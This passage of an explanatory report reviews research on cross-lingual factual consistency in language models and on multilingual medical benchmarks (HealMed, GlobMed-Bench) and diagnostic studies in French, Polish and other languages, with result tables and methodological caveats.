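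| Model and training | Accuracy, 9 higher-resource languages | Accuracy, 3 lower-resource languages | Same right answer in all 12 | Same wrong answer in all 12 | Free-form accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, original | 46.7 | 37.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 50.8 | 41.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 25.9 |
| Direct consistency optimisation | 47.6 | 39.5 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 30.9 |
| CM-Align | 49.8 | 38.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 36.4 |
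| Reinforcement learning | 49.4 | 38.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 33.0 |
| Continued pretraining | 46.5 | 37.8 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, original | 54.2 | 42.3 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 47.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 61.1 | 48.1 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 50.5 |
| Direct consistency optimisation | 59.4 | 48.1 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 47.1 |
| CM-Align | 57.1 | 44.1 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 53.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 59.4 | 45.7 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 57.1 |
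| Continued pretraining | 49.0 | 39.6 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 38.9 |

Fine-tuning gave the best multiple-choice accuracy. It barely changed OLMo's consistency across languages, but it raised the share of facts that Qwen got right in all 12 languages from 5.3% to 8.7%. The team suggests that the effects of training in one language spread to others when the model already represents those languages similarly.

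Direct consistency optimisation produced the largest gains in consistency, but on Qwen those gains did not extend to free-form answers. The team attributes this to the method mainly shifting probability among answers the model could already reach, which helps little when there are no options to choose from. For free-form answers, reinforcement learning worked best on Qwen, while CM-Align worked best on OLMo, whose English is much stronger than its other languages.

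The free-form gains partly reflect better-formed answers. In Arabic, reinforcement learning raised OLMo's free-form accuracy from 7.9% to 20.7%, but its multiple-choice accuracy only from 25.7% to 26.6%, barely better than guessing. Before training, OLMo often replied with a random number, the word "what" or a mixture of languages, and most of the improvement came from fewer such replies. It also sometimes gave the right answer in the wrong language, such as "London" instead of the Spanish "Londres". Reinforcement learning corrected some of these errors but introduced nearly as many, mostly in proper names, which Wikidata often lists in their English form.

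Continued pretraining reduced free-form accuracy in both models. But it helped with Swahili, the language with the least text in the collection. Qwen scored 48.6% in Swahili when the team fine-tuned it after continued pretraining, compared with 40.5% from fine-tuning alone.

The gains from consistency training can also carry over to other subjects. Liu and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen on 390 questions about high-school microeconomics. In languages other than English, its accuracy rose from 46.3% to 50.1% in anatomy and from 63.8% to 70.8% in medical genetics. Its anatomy accuracy in those languages was still about 20 points lower than in English.

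### Consistency beyond accuracy

A more accurate model is automatically more consistent, because right answers match each other. Diskind and colleagues test whether a method adds any consistency beyond this. They sort pairs of answers to the same question in two languages into three groups: both right, one right, and both wrong. They then measure how often answers in each group matched before the method was used, and apply those rates to the new number of pairs in each group to estimate the consistency expected from the change in accuracy alone.

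For example, suppose a model gives 100 pairs of answers. In 40 pairs both answers are right, and all of these match. In 30 only one answer is right, and none of these match. In the other 30 both are wrong, and 6 of these match. The model's consistency is therefore 46%. A new method then changes the groups to 60, 20 and 20. If the same share of each group matched as before, 60 + 0 + 4 = 64 pairs would match, so higher accuracy alone should raise consistency to 64%. If the actual figure is 70%, higher accuracy does not explain the other 6 points.

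Diskind and colleagues applied this test to their method of having a model work through a question in several languages. With direct questioning, 49.8% of pairs matched. When the model worked through the question in 13 languages and took a majority vote, 74.1% matched. A match rate of 68.1% would be expected from the accuracy gain alone, so accuracy accounts for about three quarters of the improvement, or all but 6 points. When the model made a single attempt in a language it chose, the match rate was 4.3 points higher than expected from accuracy alone. Both excesses were statistically significant.

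Diskind and colleagues value this extra consistency because it makes a model more predictable. But two right answers nearly always match, and a right answer should not match a wrong one, so most of the extra consistency probably comes from pairs of wrong answers that match. These matches don't help the person asking, and they make errors harder to find, because someone who compares the answers in two languages no longer sees a difference.

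*PolyFact* reports counts that suggest the same conclusion, though it did not run this test. Direct consistency optimisation raised OLMo's accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, while the share of facts with the same wrong answer in all 12 languages rose from 1.5% to 4.1%.

### Changing a model's activity while it answers

Other methods change the model's internal activity as it produces an answer, without changing its parameters. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (July 2026) tests whether steering can make the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model answer a question asked in English as it would if asked in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many of the questions, such as one about the citizenship of the chess player Boris Spassky, have more than one valid answer.

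Steering starts with pairs of answers, one that the model tends to give in English and one that it tends to give in another language, such as German. The researcher recorded the model's activity at one layer for each answer, subtracted the English recording from the German one, and averaged the differences over all pairs. Multiplying this average by a chosen strength and adding it to the model's activity pushes the model's English answers towards the German pattern.

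The main measure is the distance between the two sets of answers, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. In the setting with the clearest results, steering reduced the distance from 0.524 to 0.436 for German and from 0.583 to 0.504 for Bulgarian. The change for Spanish was not statistically significant. Instructing the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person living in the country worked better for all three languages, reducing the distance to 0.396 for German. Each test covered only about 25 subjects per language, so small differences between the methods mean little.

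Steering also had worse side effects. On ordinary facts that needed no correction, one version of the Bulgarian vector worsened the results for 182 subjects and improved them for 36. For Spanish, the figures were 234 and 58. The instruction changed these answers much less. It also worked on everyday questions, such as what to do with empty plastic bottles, which Germans return to a shop for a deposit. The model chose the local answer 86% of the time with the instruction, compared with 33% with either steering or no intervention. All these results measure how closely the answers follow the target pattern, not whether they are correct.

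RoSh, which Ahmad and colleagues published in September 2026, has a narrower purpose: to help a model use the information already in its activity when it judges whether a claim is true. RoSh shifts and rotates the activity for each language so that it lines up with the activity for English:

new activity = (activity − average for the language) × R + average for English,

where R is a rotation.

Their example works in two dimensions. Suppose the model bases its verdict only on the first number of each pair. In English, true claims are at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the verdicts are correct. In Arabic, true claims are at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3). The first number is 4 or 6 for both true and false claims, so only the second number separates them. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), moves (4, 7) to (−1, 2), and a quarter turn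 clockwise takes it to (2, 1), the position of a true claim in English. Adding the English average changes nothing here because it is (0, 0).

Ahmad and colleagues used 750 claims that exist in both languages to find the rotation R that brings the two sets of activity closest together. They applied this correction at up to three layers. A rotation preserves all distances, so it neither adds nor removes information about whether a claim is true. When they allowed any linear transformation instead, the results were worse than with no correction.

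They tested eight models on another 750 claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. Outside English, average accuracy rose from 72.7% to 75.7%, and the carry-over rate from 84.3% to 87.7%. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average gap to English shrank from 0.046 to 0.011. The smallest Llama model improved from 0.523 to 0.841 in Arabic, but DeepSeek-67B only from 0.642 to 0.658. Of the 56 combinations of model and language, 51 improved, and the largest loss was 0.005. English results did not change because the correction applies only to the other languages.

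RoSh requires a set of parallel claims in each language and access to a model's internal activity, which users of most commercial models do not have. Ahmad and colleagues tested single-word verdicts, so the results may not extend to a model that reasons at length or writes a full answer.

### How agreement can spread an error

Direct consistency optimisation can also spread a wrong answer from one language to another. If the model gives Sydney 80% in English and Canberra 60% in Swahili, the same multiplication produces 73% for Sydney in both languages, so the model's preferred answer in Swahili changes from correct to wrong.

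Zhang and colleagues warn that a poor English answer can mislead training in other languages, so CM-Align uses the English answer that agrees best with the model's other attempts. But a model can repeat the same mistake across attempts. Diskind and colleagues give the example of a Portuguese question about what goes into Gloriao, a hot drink, besides burnt sugar, boiled water and spirits. The model answered "lemon zest" when it worked through English and "coffee", the right answer, when it worked in Portuguese. If "lemon zest" were its usual answer in English, CM-Align would train the model towards that answer in Portuguese.

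The danger is smaller in mathematics. Wrong calculations can lead to many different numbers, so a number that many attempts share is usually right. On factual questions, a model can make the same plausible guess in several languages. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) rewarded models for agreeing across languages on maths problems, without giving them any right answers. The average accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 rose from 55.2% to 76.9%. The gains were uneven, and the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy in Swahili fell from 19.8% to 17.6%.

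Liu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that trains a model towards the majority answer across languages. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the earlier method raised consistency by 3.0 points, but accuracy fell by 2.2 points in English and 5.0 in other languages. They attribute such losses to languages the model handles less well, where its near-random answers can distort the majority vote. Their own method raised both consistency and accuracy on the same model.

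Training for consistency causes a different problem when the right answer depends on the country. If a German answer about empty bottles were trained to match an American one, it would recommend the recycling bin instead of the deposit machine. Liu and colleagues caution that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase such legitimate differences. The *PolyFact* results cannot show how often this would happen, because the team chose facts that should have the same answer everywhere.

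### Facts that the model never learned

None of the agreement methods adds a fact that the model lacks in every language. In Diskind and colleagues' experiment on facts from a single Wikipedia, the model worked through each question in a fixed set of languages. Every attempt was wrong for 20.7% of the questions, so no way of combining the answers could have produced the right one. The share of missing facts may be higher, since lucky guesses counted as correct.

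RoSh has a similar limit, since a rotation cannot restore what the models had encoded less well outside English. This weaker encoding accounted for slightly more than half of the original gap. The gap still shrank by about three quarters because, after the correction, the models made more efficient use of what they had encoded in the other languages than in English.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, but only if someone has first collected and checked them in each language. This is difficult even for simple facts. *PolyFact* had to drop every question about currencies because no currency had a name in all 12 languages on Wikidata.

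## Medical questions put to 14 models in nine languages

A good medical answer depends on medical knowledge, a correct reading of the case and, unless the model only picks an option, clear writing in the user's language. *HealMed*, a benchmark from August 2026, tests all three with 1,000 parallel items in each of nine languages: English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The HealMed team chose the English items from nine existing datasets and translated them by machine, and medical experts then checked the translations.

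### Three kinds of question

Of the 1,000 items, 300 are multiple-choice questions, most of them from Spanish and American professional exams. In one, the options for what a motor neuron connects to at the motor end-plate are smooth muscle, skeletal muscle (the correct answer), cardiac muscle, a muscle spindle and a tendon.

In another 300 items, the model has to decide whether one statement supports or contradicts another. In one of them, the first statement describes an experiment on whether the drug sucralfate prevents duodenal ulcers in rats, and the second concludes that a different substance, tubastatin A, prevents them. Half of the items come from research abstracts and half from notes on patients' medical histories, for which the model can also answer "neutral."

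The remaining 400 are open questions, such as "What is the pathophysiology of asthma?" DeepSeek-V3 answered in Thai that chronic inflammation narrows the airways and makes them overreact to triggers. GPT-5.5 graded each answer from 1 to 5 on completeness, agreement with a reference answer, medical consensus, appropriateness and safety. It gave the asthma answer 4 for completeness, because some mechanisms were missing, and 5 for everything else, for an average of 4.8.

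### What the averages hide

The team averaged each model's accuracy on the 600 items with fixed options over the six source datasets. It then subtracted the average for Thai, Swahili and Zulu from the average for the six higher-resource languages. The 14 entries cover 13 models because Qwen3-32B appears both with and without written reasoning.

The five proprietary models had the smallest gaps. The gap was 21.7 percentage points for Qwen3-32B with reasoning, and 13.6 to 20.8 for the three medically specialised models. The table shows ten of the 14 entries, with accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points. The language columns are averages calculated from *HealMed*'s scores for each dataset.

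| Model | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu | Gap between language groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 78.6 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7 | 86.2 | 84.8 | 80.9 | 2.4 |
| o4-mini | 87.4 | 85.0 | 82.3 | 77.6 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 78.6 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 72.6 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 49.8 | 9.7 |
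| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 76.9 | 68.2 | 60.7 | 41.0 | 13.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B (medical) | 80.7 | 77.9 | 56.9 | 43.9 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 81.8 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 30.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.0 | 70.4 | 45.3 | 25.7 | 26.8 |

The gap in the last column doesn't reliably show how much accuracy drops in any one language. Across all 14 entries, accuracy was on average 2.1 to 3.8 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English. The drop was 6.1 points in Japanese, 6.5 in Chinese, 5.9 in Thai, 15.4 in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. Because the drop in Thai is close to those in Japanese and Chinese, counting Thai as lower-resource makes that group's results look better than they would with only Swahili and Zulu. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B lost less than 2 points between English and Thai and more than 51 between English and Zulu. Even Claude Sonnet 5, with a gap of only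 5.5 points, lost 13 points in Zulu.

Overall scores can also mislead. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-72B had nearly the same average across the nine languages (65.3% and 65.0%), but their gaps were 9.7 and 26.8 points. A clinic that chose between them on English scores would pick Qwen, which is 6 points ahead, but would get about half as many right answers in Zulu as with Gemma.

The proprietary models were also newer. Four of the five came out between December 2025 and June 2026, whereas the open models date from September 2024 to May 2025. Age can't fully explain the difference, though, because o4-mini came out in the same month as Qwen3-32B and had a gap of only 3.7 points.

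Small differences in score among the best models mean little. Each multiple-choice dataset contributes 75 questions, so one answer changes a model's score on that dataset by 1.3 points. On the American exam questions, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% in Thai and Swahili but 92.0% in English, a difference of four questions.

### Open answers

Ten of the models answered the open questions. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 out of 5 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both. The other eight models all scored lower in the lower-resource languages. Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.35 points lower, and the medically specialised models scored 0.50 to 1.38 points lower.

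The grader also flagged specific problems. The figures below are percentages of the answers from all ten models.

| Problem | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unsuitable medical terms | 50.0 | 64.2 |
| Major fluency problems | 39.6 | 52.7 |
| Wrong language, or languages mixed | 17.0 | 30.9 |
| Safety score of 1 or 2 | 16.6 | 22.5 |

Problems with terminology were about three times as common as low safety scores. But about one in six Swahili answers and more than one in five Zulu answers scored 2 or lower for safety, and even a 2 means that following the answer could cause moderate harm. These figures mostly reflect the eight weaker models, so they probably overstate the risk with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash.

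The scores may not be fully comparable across languages. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.10 in English, 4.23 in Zulu and 4.57 in Chinese. It is unlikely to have better medical knowledge in Zulu than in English, so the grader may have been stricter with English answers, or the answers may have differed in length and detail.

The team counted refusals for four proprietary models, with 400 answers per language, and found that they almost never refused. GPT-4o refused six questions in Swahili and eight in Zulu. Across all nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused two, o4-mini one and Gemini 3 Flash none. The models were right to answer, since the questions were legitimate, but refusals this rare can't be relied on to warn users that a model is weak in their language. The team did not report refusals for the open models, which gave the worst answers.

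### Yoruba and Wolof

In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models in 12 languages, using larger samples from the same six datasets as *HealMed*. Their benchmark, GlobMed-Bench, first appeared in January 2026. It leaves out Thai but adds French, Korean, Yoruba and Wolof, a language spoken mainly in Senegal. Each model answered 9,670 items per language, five times each. *HealMed* took seven of its eight sets of machine translations from the same project, so the two benchmarks are not independent. Experts rated only samples of the GlobMed-Bench translations.

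The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on HeadQA, a set of questions from Spanish exams for specialist health-care posts.

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.4 | 86.7 | 79.6 | 71.6 | 57.5 |
| o4-mini | 90.3 | 86.7 | 82.5 | 76.1 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 84.1 | 77.4 | 69.8 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.7 | 77.1 | 64.7 | 58.5 | 51.1 |

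GPT-5 lost less than 4 points in Swahili but 33 in Wolof. Much of the Wolof loss comes from the model itself rather than from bad translations. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 78.5% of the same Wolof questions correctly in its first run, compared with 88.6% in English, so most of the Wolof questions must have been clear enough to answer.

Written reasoning helped most in the languages where models were weakest. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did no better than DeepSeek-V3 in English, but it scored 7 points higher in Swahili, 13 in Zulu, 11 in Yoruba and 15 in Wolof. Reasoning may help by letting a model work through a question in a language it handles better. Diskind and colleagues' experiment on working through other languages supports this explanation. The HealMed team also examined 15 Thai answers from HuatuoGPT-o1-72B and found that seven contained visible reasoning,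 all mainly in English. In Japanese, though, seven of nine such passages were mainly in Japanese. GPT-5 ran at its "minimal" reasoning setting, so it might have done better in Wolof with more reasoning.

Some of the smaller gaps may come from translating the questions. When the original questions were in English, Yang, Li and colleagues found that most models did significantly worse in most other languages, including higher-resource ones. When the originals were in Spanish, the differences among higher-resource languages were much smaller. If English had a large advantage, it should have appeared with the Spanish questions too. The lower-resource languages trailed in both cases.

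### Scores below guessing

Some scores are lower than random guessing would give, so missing knowledge can't explain them. On the Zulu version of one set of Spanish exam questions in *HealMed*, Qwen3-32B without reasoning got one of 75 right. Guessing among the five options would have got about 15 right. In one GlobMed-Bench run, o4-mini scored 20.8% in Wolof on the statements about patients' medical histories, where guessing among three options gives 33%.

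A model with no knowledge of a subject should still score about as well as chance if it always picks an option. Scores far below chance suggest that many replies did not name a valid option. The HealMed prompts included an instruction, in the language of the question, to reply with a single letter, and the settings capped replies at 32 tokens. A model that misinterpreted the Zulu instruction or began with an explanation could have reached that limit before giving its choice.

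The same model can score very differently on similar tests. Qwen2.5-72B scored 9.3% in Zulu on HealMed's 75 HeadQA questions and 44.0% on GlobMed-Bench's larger set. That difference is too big for chance, and the prompts or settings probably account for much of it. The largest Zulu and Wolof losses thus combine missing knowledge with a failure to follow the test's instructions. Failing to follow instructions matters when software reads the model's output, but less when a person reads the whole reply.

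### Medical training does not reliably close the gap

Developers make specialised medical models by training a general model further on medical material. In HealMed, MedGemma 27B scored 6 points higher in English than Gemma 3 27B, the general model it is based on, but 9 points lower in Zulu, so specialisation widened the gap between the two languages. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B gained 4 points in English and 18 in Zulu over its base model, Qwen2.5-72B, so the gap narrowed.

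GlobMed-Bench shows the opposite pattern for Zulu. On HeadQA, MedGemma scored 65.9% in Zulu, above Gemma's 62.3%, while HuatuoGPT scored 29.5%, below Qwen's 44.0%. Because the two benchmarks disagree, neither is enough to establish how medical training affects a model's performance in Zulu. Medical training does not reliably help even on average across languages. MedGemma 27B's overall accuracy on GlobMed-Bench was 6 points higher than Gemma's, but several other medical models scored lower than the general models they came from, some by more than 20 points.

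Training in the languages themselves has clearer effects. Yang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned small models on medical questions in all 12 languages. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 57.3% for the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma and from 43.8% to 62.2% for a Qwen3 model of the same size.

Part of that gain came from learning to answer in the required form. On the two-option questions about research abstracts, the Qwen3 model's accuracy in Wolof rose from 3.2% to 69.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the 66-point rise left the trained model only about 20 points better than chance. It was still 19 points behind its English score.

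### Models from autumn 2026

*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions. These fast decision models return a probability for each option without writing any text. They answered the same 1,089 medical exam questions in seven languages, and all four did best in English. Accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points lower in German and 20 to 39 points lower in Yoruba. Clef-flash, a model with 9.5 billion parameters, dropped the most, from 93% in English to 54% in Yoruba.

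These results probably overstate the gap for the strongest current models. Decision models cannot reason in writing, which seems to have helped DeepSeek-R1 most in the African languages. Yang, Vrettos and colleagues also did not test larger frontier models. Their translated questions came from the medical part of Global MMLU, where Claude Fable 5.1 has a high average but its Yoruba score is unknown.

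The gap between two higher-resource languages may have disappeared on exam questions. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) gave models 172 rheumatology questions from Spain's exam for specialist training, in Spanish and in English. GPT-6 Sol answered 171 correctly in each language, missing the same question both times. GPT-6 Luna, run as a decision model, got 168 right in both.

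### What exam questions leave out

A near-perfect exam score is weak evidence that a model can diagnose. Madrid-García and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Sol on 52 case descriptions in English, each with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses. Its accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 99.4% on the exam questions. Many of the cases involved rare diseases, so the drop is partly due to harder material. But exam writers also select and arrange the relevant facts, while a published case leaves more of that to the model.

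Another weakness of public exam questions is that models may have seen them in training, which Yang, Vrettos and colleagues warn can raise scores on text questions. Models are more likely to have seen the original English or Spanish version than a new Zulu translation, so better recall of the test could explain some of the measured gap.

HealMed's items are also single questions with no follow-up, whereas a doctor has to ask questions to find out what is wrong. On the strict measure in *KlinikeBench* (2026), a model passes a task only if it reaches the right diagnosis, takes all the required clinical actions and asks every essential question. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28.8% of 333 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 24.3%. A Swahili speaker would depend on the same skills, with the added risk that the model misunderstands a symptom or uses the wrong term for it.

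*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on cases from clinical practice, including their medical images, and compared the answers with what happened to each patient. All seven did poorly. Clinicians had picked each case for a feature they expected to mislead a model, so the results show where these systems fail but don't measure how often they fail with ordinary patients.

HealMed leaves out local guidelines by design, because its parallel questions must have the same right answer in every language. A Zulu question is therefore often a Spanish or American exam question translated into Zulu. It can test whether a model's medical knowledge carries over to Zulu, but not whether its advice fits the drugs and treatment rules of a South African clinic. The grader found advice unsuited to particular groups of patients, including those in particular regions, in fewer than 3% of open answers, but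 its reference answers were translated from English and it had no local guidelines to check against.

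## Diagnoses written in French and in English

A doctor who consults a model about a patient has to decide from the model's explanation whether to trust its diagnosis. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) compares both the diagnoses and the explanations that five models gave in French and in English.

The team at Nantes University Hospital wrote 180 vignettes (short case descriptions) in French, covering 16 specialties, including cardiology and psychiatry. Each contains everything needed to reach one expected diagnosis. Some are invented, some are adapted from textbooks and lectures, and some are based on real patients. Two physicians then translated them into English and cross-checked the translations.

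Because the originals are in French, anything lost in translation would lower the English score, which makes it hard to blame an English advantage on bad translation. (A translator can also make a text clearer, so the objection doesn't disappear entirely.)

The team gave each vignette once in French and once in English to GPT-4-Turbo, Llama-3.1-405B and BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, in August and September 2024, and to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 in July 2025. The prompt told the model to act as a doctor, give a final diagnosis and explain its reasoning. Only the vignette and the answer changed language, while the instructions stayed in English. A French doctor would probably write the instructions in French too, and the experiment doesn't show what difference that would make.

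### Scoring one answer out of 18

Two physicians scored every answer independently on six criteria.

| Criterion | Points | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the findings | 5 | Interpreting every useful detail in the case |
| Outside knowledge | 3 | Adding only correct and useful medical facts, or none |
| Alternative diagnoses | 1 | Naming relevant alternatives, if the case calls for them |
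| Logical structure | 4 | Coherent reasoning that leads to the right diagnosis |
| Expression | 2 | No language errors |
| Final diagnosis | 3 | An exact match with the physicians' diagnosis |

In an invented case, a patient has a fever of 38.5°C, very low blood pressure and purplish patches on the skin that don't fade when pressed (purpura). The expected diagnosis is septic shock, a life-threatening drop in blood pressure caused by infection. In English, a model identifies all three signs, considers and rejects a severe allergic reaction, and diagnoses septic shock, which earns it all 18 points.

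In French, the same model also diagnoses septic shock through sensible reasoning, but it only repeats the description of the skin and mentions no alternative diagnosis. It gets 4 out of 5 for the findings, because its analysis is incomplete but sufficient, and 0 out of 1 for alternatives. Its total is 16, although its diagnosis earns the same 3 points as in English.

A wrong diagnosis would still get 1 point out of 3, but it would also lower other scores. The score for the findings would fall to 2 if the analysis led to the wrong conclusion, and even coherent reasoning would get only 3 out of 4. The reasoning scores therefore partly measure whether the diagnosis was right.

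### Where the French answers lost points

The last two columns show the percentage of scores that were full marks, in English and then in French.

| Model | English advantage, in points out of 18 | 95% confidence interval | Alternative diagnoses | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.91 | 0.66 to 1.17 | 81.7 / 67.5 | 68.1 / 63.3 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.78 | 0.28 to 1.28 | 13.1 / 10.3 | 26.4 / 20.6 |
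| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.25 to 0.73 | 78.1 / 65.0 | 77.8 / 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 | 0.10 to 0.64 | 64.7 / 56.7 | 78.1 / 76.1 |
| o3 | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.27 | 95.0 / 95.3 | 85.8 / 86.4 |

Four of the five models did significantly better in English, though even Llama's gap was only 5% of the scale. The better language also varied from case to case. Llama scored higher in English on 112 vignettes, higher in French on 41, and the same in both on 27.

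The final diagnosis score differed significantly between French and English only for Llama, by 0.11 points, and that difference was not significant in a second test that averaged the two physicians' scores for each case before comparing the languages. This doesn't prove that the diagnoses were equally good in both languages, and GPT-4-Turbo got full marks for its diagnosis about 6 percentage points less often in French.

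Most of the gap between French and English comes from the reasoning, partly because it is worth most of the points. The final diagnosis is worth 17% of the total and accounts for about 12% of the gap for both Llama and GPT-4-Turbo. The alternative diagnoses are worth 6% of the total but account for 15% of Llama's gap and 27% of GPT-4-Turbo's. In French, Llama also made poorer use of the findings, and both models' reasoning was less well ordered.

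A missing alternative matters more to a clinician than its single point in the score suggests. When the diagnosis is wrong, a list of other possibilities may prompt the doctor to order another test. A French-speaking doctor using GPT-4-Turbo would see such a list less often than an English-speaking one. BioMistral's explanations were also a worse guide in French to whether the diagnosis was right. The correlation between its explanation and diagnosis scores was 0.75 in English and 0.60 in French. The other models showed no significant difference in this correlation between the two languages.

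The answer format may explain why weaker explanations rarely came with worse diagnoses. The prompt listed the diagnosis first and the reasoning second. If GPT-4-Turbo and Llama, which have no separate reasoning stage, followed that order, they wrote the diagnosis before explaining it.

### How reliable the scores are

The two physicians agreed only moderately. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters give identical scores, averaged 0.48. It was above 0.8 for BioMistral but only 0.15 to 0.22 for o3. The figure for o3 is low partly because nearly all its answers scored close to 18, which left little real variation for the physicians to agree about. More seriously, they agreed barely better than chance on whether an answer deserved the point for alternative diagnoses, the criterion on which French did disproportionately badly. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for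 perfect agreement, averaged 0.12 on that criterion and 0.61 on the final diagnosis.

Random disagreement tends to make a gap harder to detect, but a consistent bias could create one. The physicians could see which language they were reading, and because they work in France, they may have noticed muddled sentences in French that they would have overlooked in English.

The statistical tests were one-sided and checked only whether English was better, so they could not have detected a French advantage. This matters little for the overall scores, because a two-sided test would double the p-values and all four significant results would still be below 0.05.

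The team also asked each question only once, which matters little for an average over 180 vignettes but makes any single French answer weak evidence.

o3's median score was the maximum in both languages, so harder cases might have revealed a gap. On the 14 vignettes that called for ruling out diagnoses step by step, o3 scored 0.89 points lower in French, but this is weak evidence because the subgroup was small and one of several. Newer models have since replaced all five that were tested.

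### Polish cases and rare diseases

*Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026), a Polish study from the same month, avoids some of these problems. The researchers gave six models 30 cases based on real patients, in Polish and in English, with instructions in the same language as the case. Each model had to propose three diagnoses, give the evidence for and against each, and choose further tests. Physicians scored the answers out of 24 against a key written for each case, and their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.97. The case-specific keys probably explain much of the improvement in agreement over the Nantes study.

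The English advantage was 6.73 points for Qwen2.5, 4.97 for Llama 3.3, 4.57 for Meditron3 and 2.78 for OpenBioLLM, each assessed with a two-sided test. As in Nantes, the advantage was clearest in the alternatives, the supporting arguments and the choice of tests. These gaps are 12% to 28% of the scale, far larger than the French ones. But the models were smaller than Llama-3.1-405B and the scoring was different, so the comparison doesn't show that Polish is harder for models than French.

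GPT-5 averaged 19.2 points out of 24 in both French and English. That left room for a higher score, so a ceiling effect can't explain the lack of a gap between languages. But with 30 cases, the margin of error was about 2 points either way, so the study could have missed a gap as large, relative to the scale, as Llama's in Nantes. Bielik, a model built in Poland, also scored about the same in both languages, but it got only 11 points.

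Diagnostic accuracy also differed little between languages in a much larger test. In *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 4,917 published cases of genetic disease in ten languages. The correct disease was among its first three suggestions in 27.0% of cases in English and in 25.4% to 28.6% in the other nine languages, including French. Each prompt listed symptoms in standard terms that experts had translated, and the model had to give its diagnoses in English. The test therefore did not measure how well the model reads ordinary clinical notes or explains its diagnoses in the other languages.

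### Advice to patients

Patients ask for advice more often than for a ranked list of diseases. In *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked four models 426 questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. One question was whether stopping denosumab, an osteoporosis drug, increases the risk of spinal fractures. They used GPT-4o to divide each answer into five parts, including the direct answer, the evidence and the advice to see a professional, and to compare each part with its English counterpart.

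The direct answers were inconsistent with the English ones in 15% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and language. The range was 38% to 78% for the evidence and guidelines and 60% to 86% for caveats about individual patients. Averaged over all five parts, the two OpenAI models were inconsistent in 40% to 48% of comparisons and the two open models in 58% to 68%.

These figures exaggerate the conflict between answers. "Inconsistent" includes parts that only partly agreed or were missing, and Turkish answers often left out the evidence or the caveats. Schlicht and colleagues also did not compare two English answers to the same question, and those might have differed in their details too. Their method measures consistency, so it can't show which answer was right. The main point was more consistent across languages than the material a reader would use to check it, much as in Nantes.

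With newer models, medical content seems stable between two higher-resource languages, English and Chinese. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Fable 5, ChatGPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 36 patient questions about a disease of the hip joint. Specialists gave every model a median of 5 out of 5 for clinical accuracy in both languages and found none of the 432 answers seriously unsafe.

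Minor safety omissions were still more common in Chinese, occurring in 16 of 216 answers compared with 8 of 216 in English. ChatGPT and Claude accounted for the difference, with five omissions each in Chinese and one each in English. Both also gave less practical guidance in Chinese. The counts are too small to rank the models.

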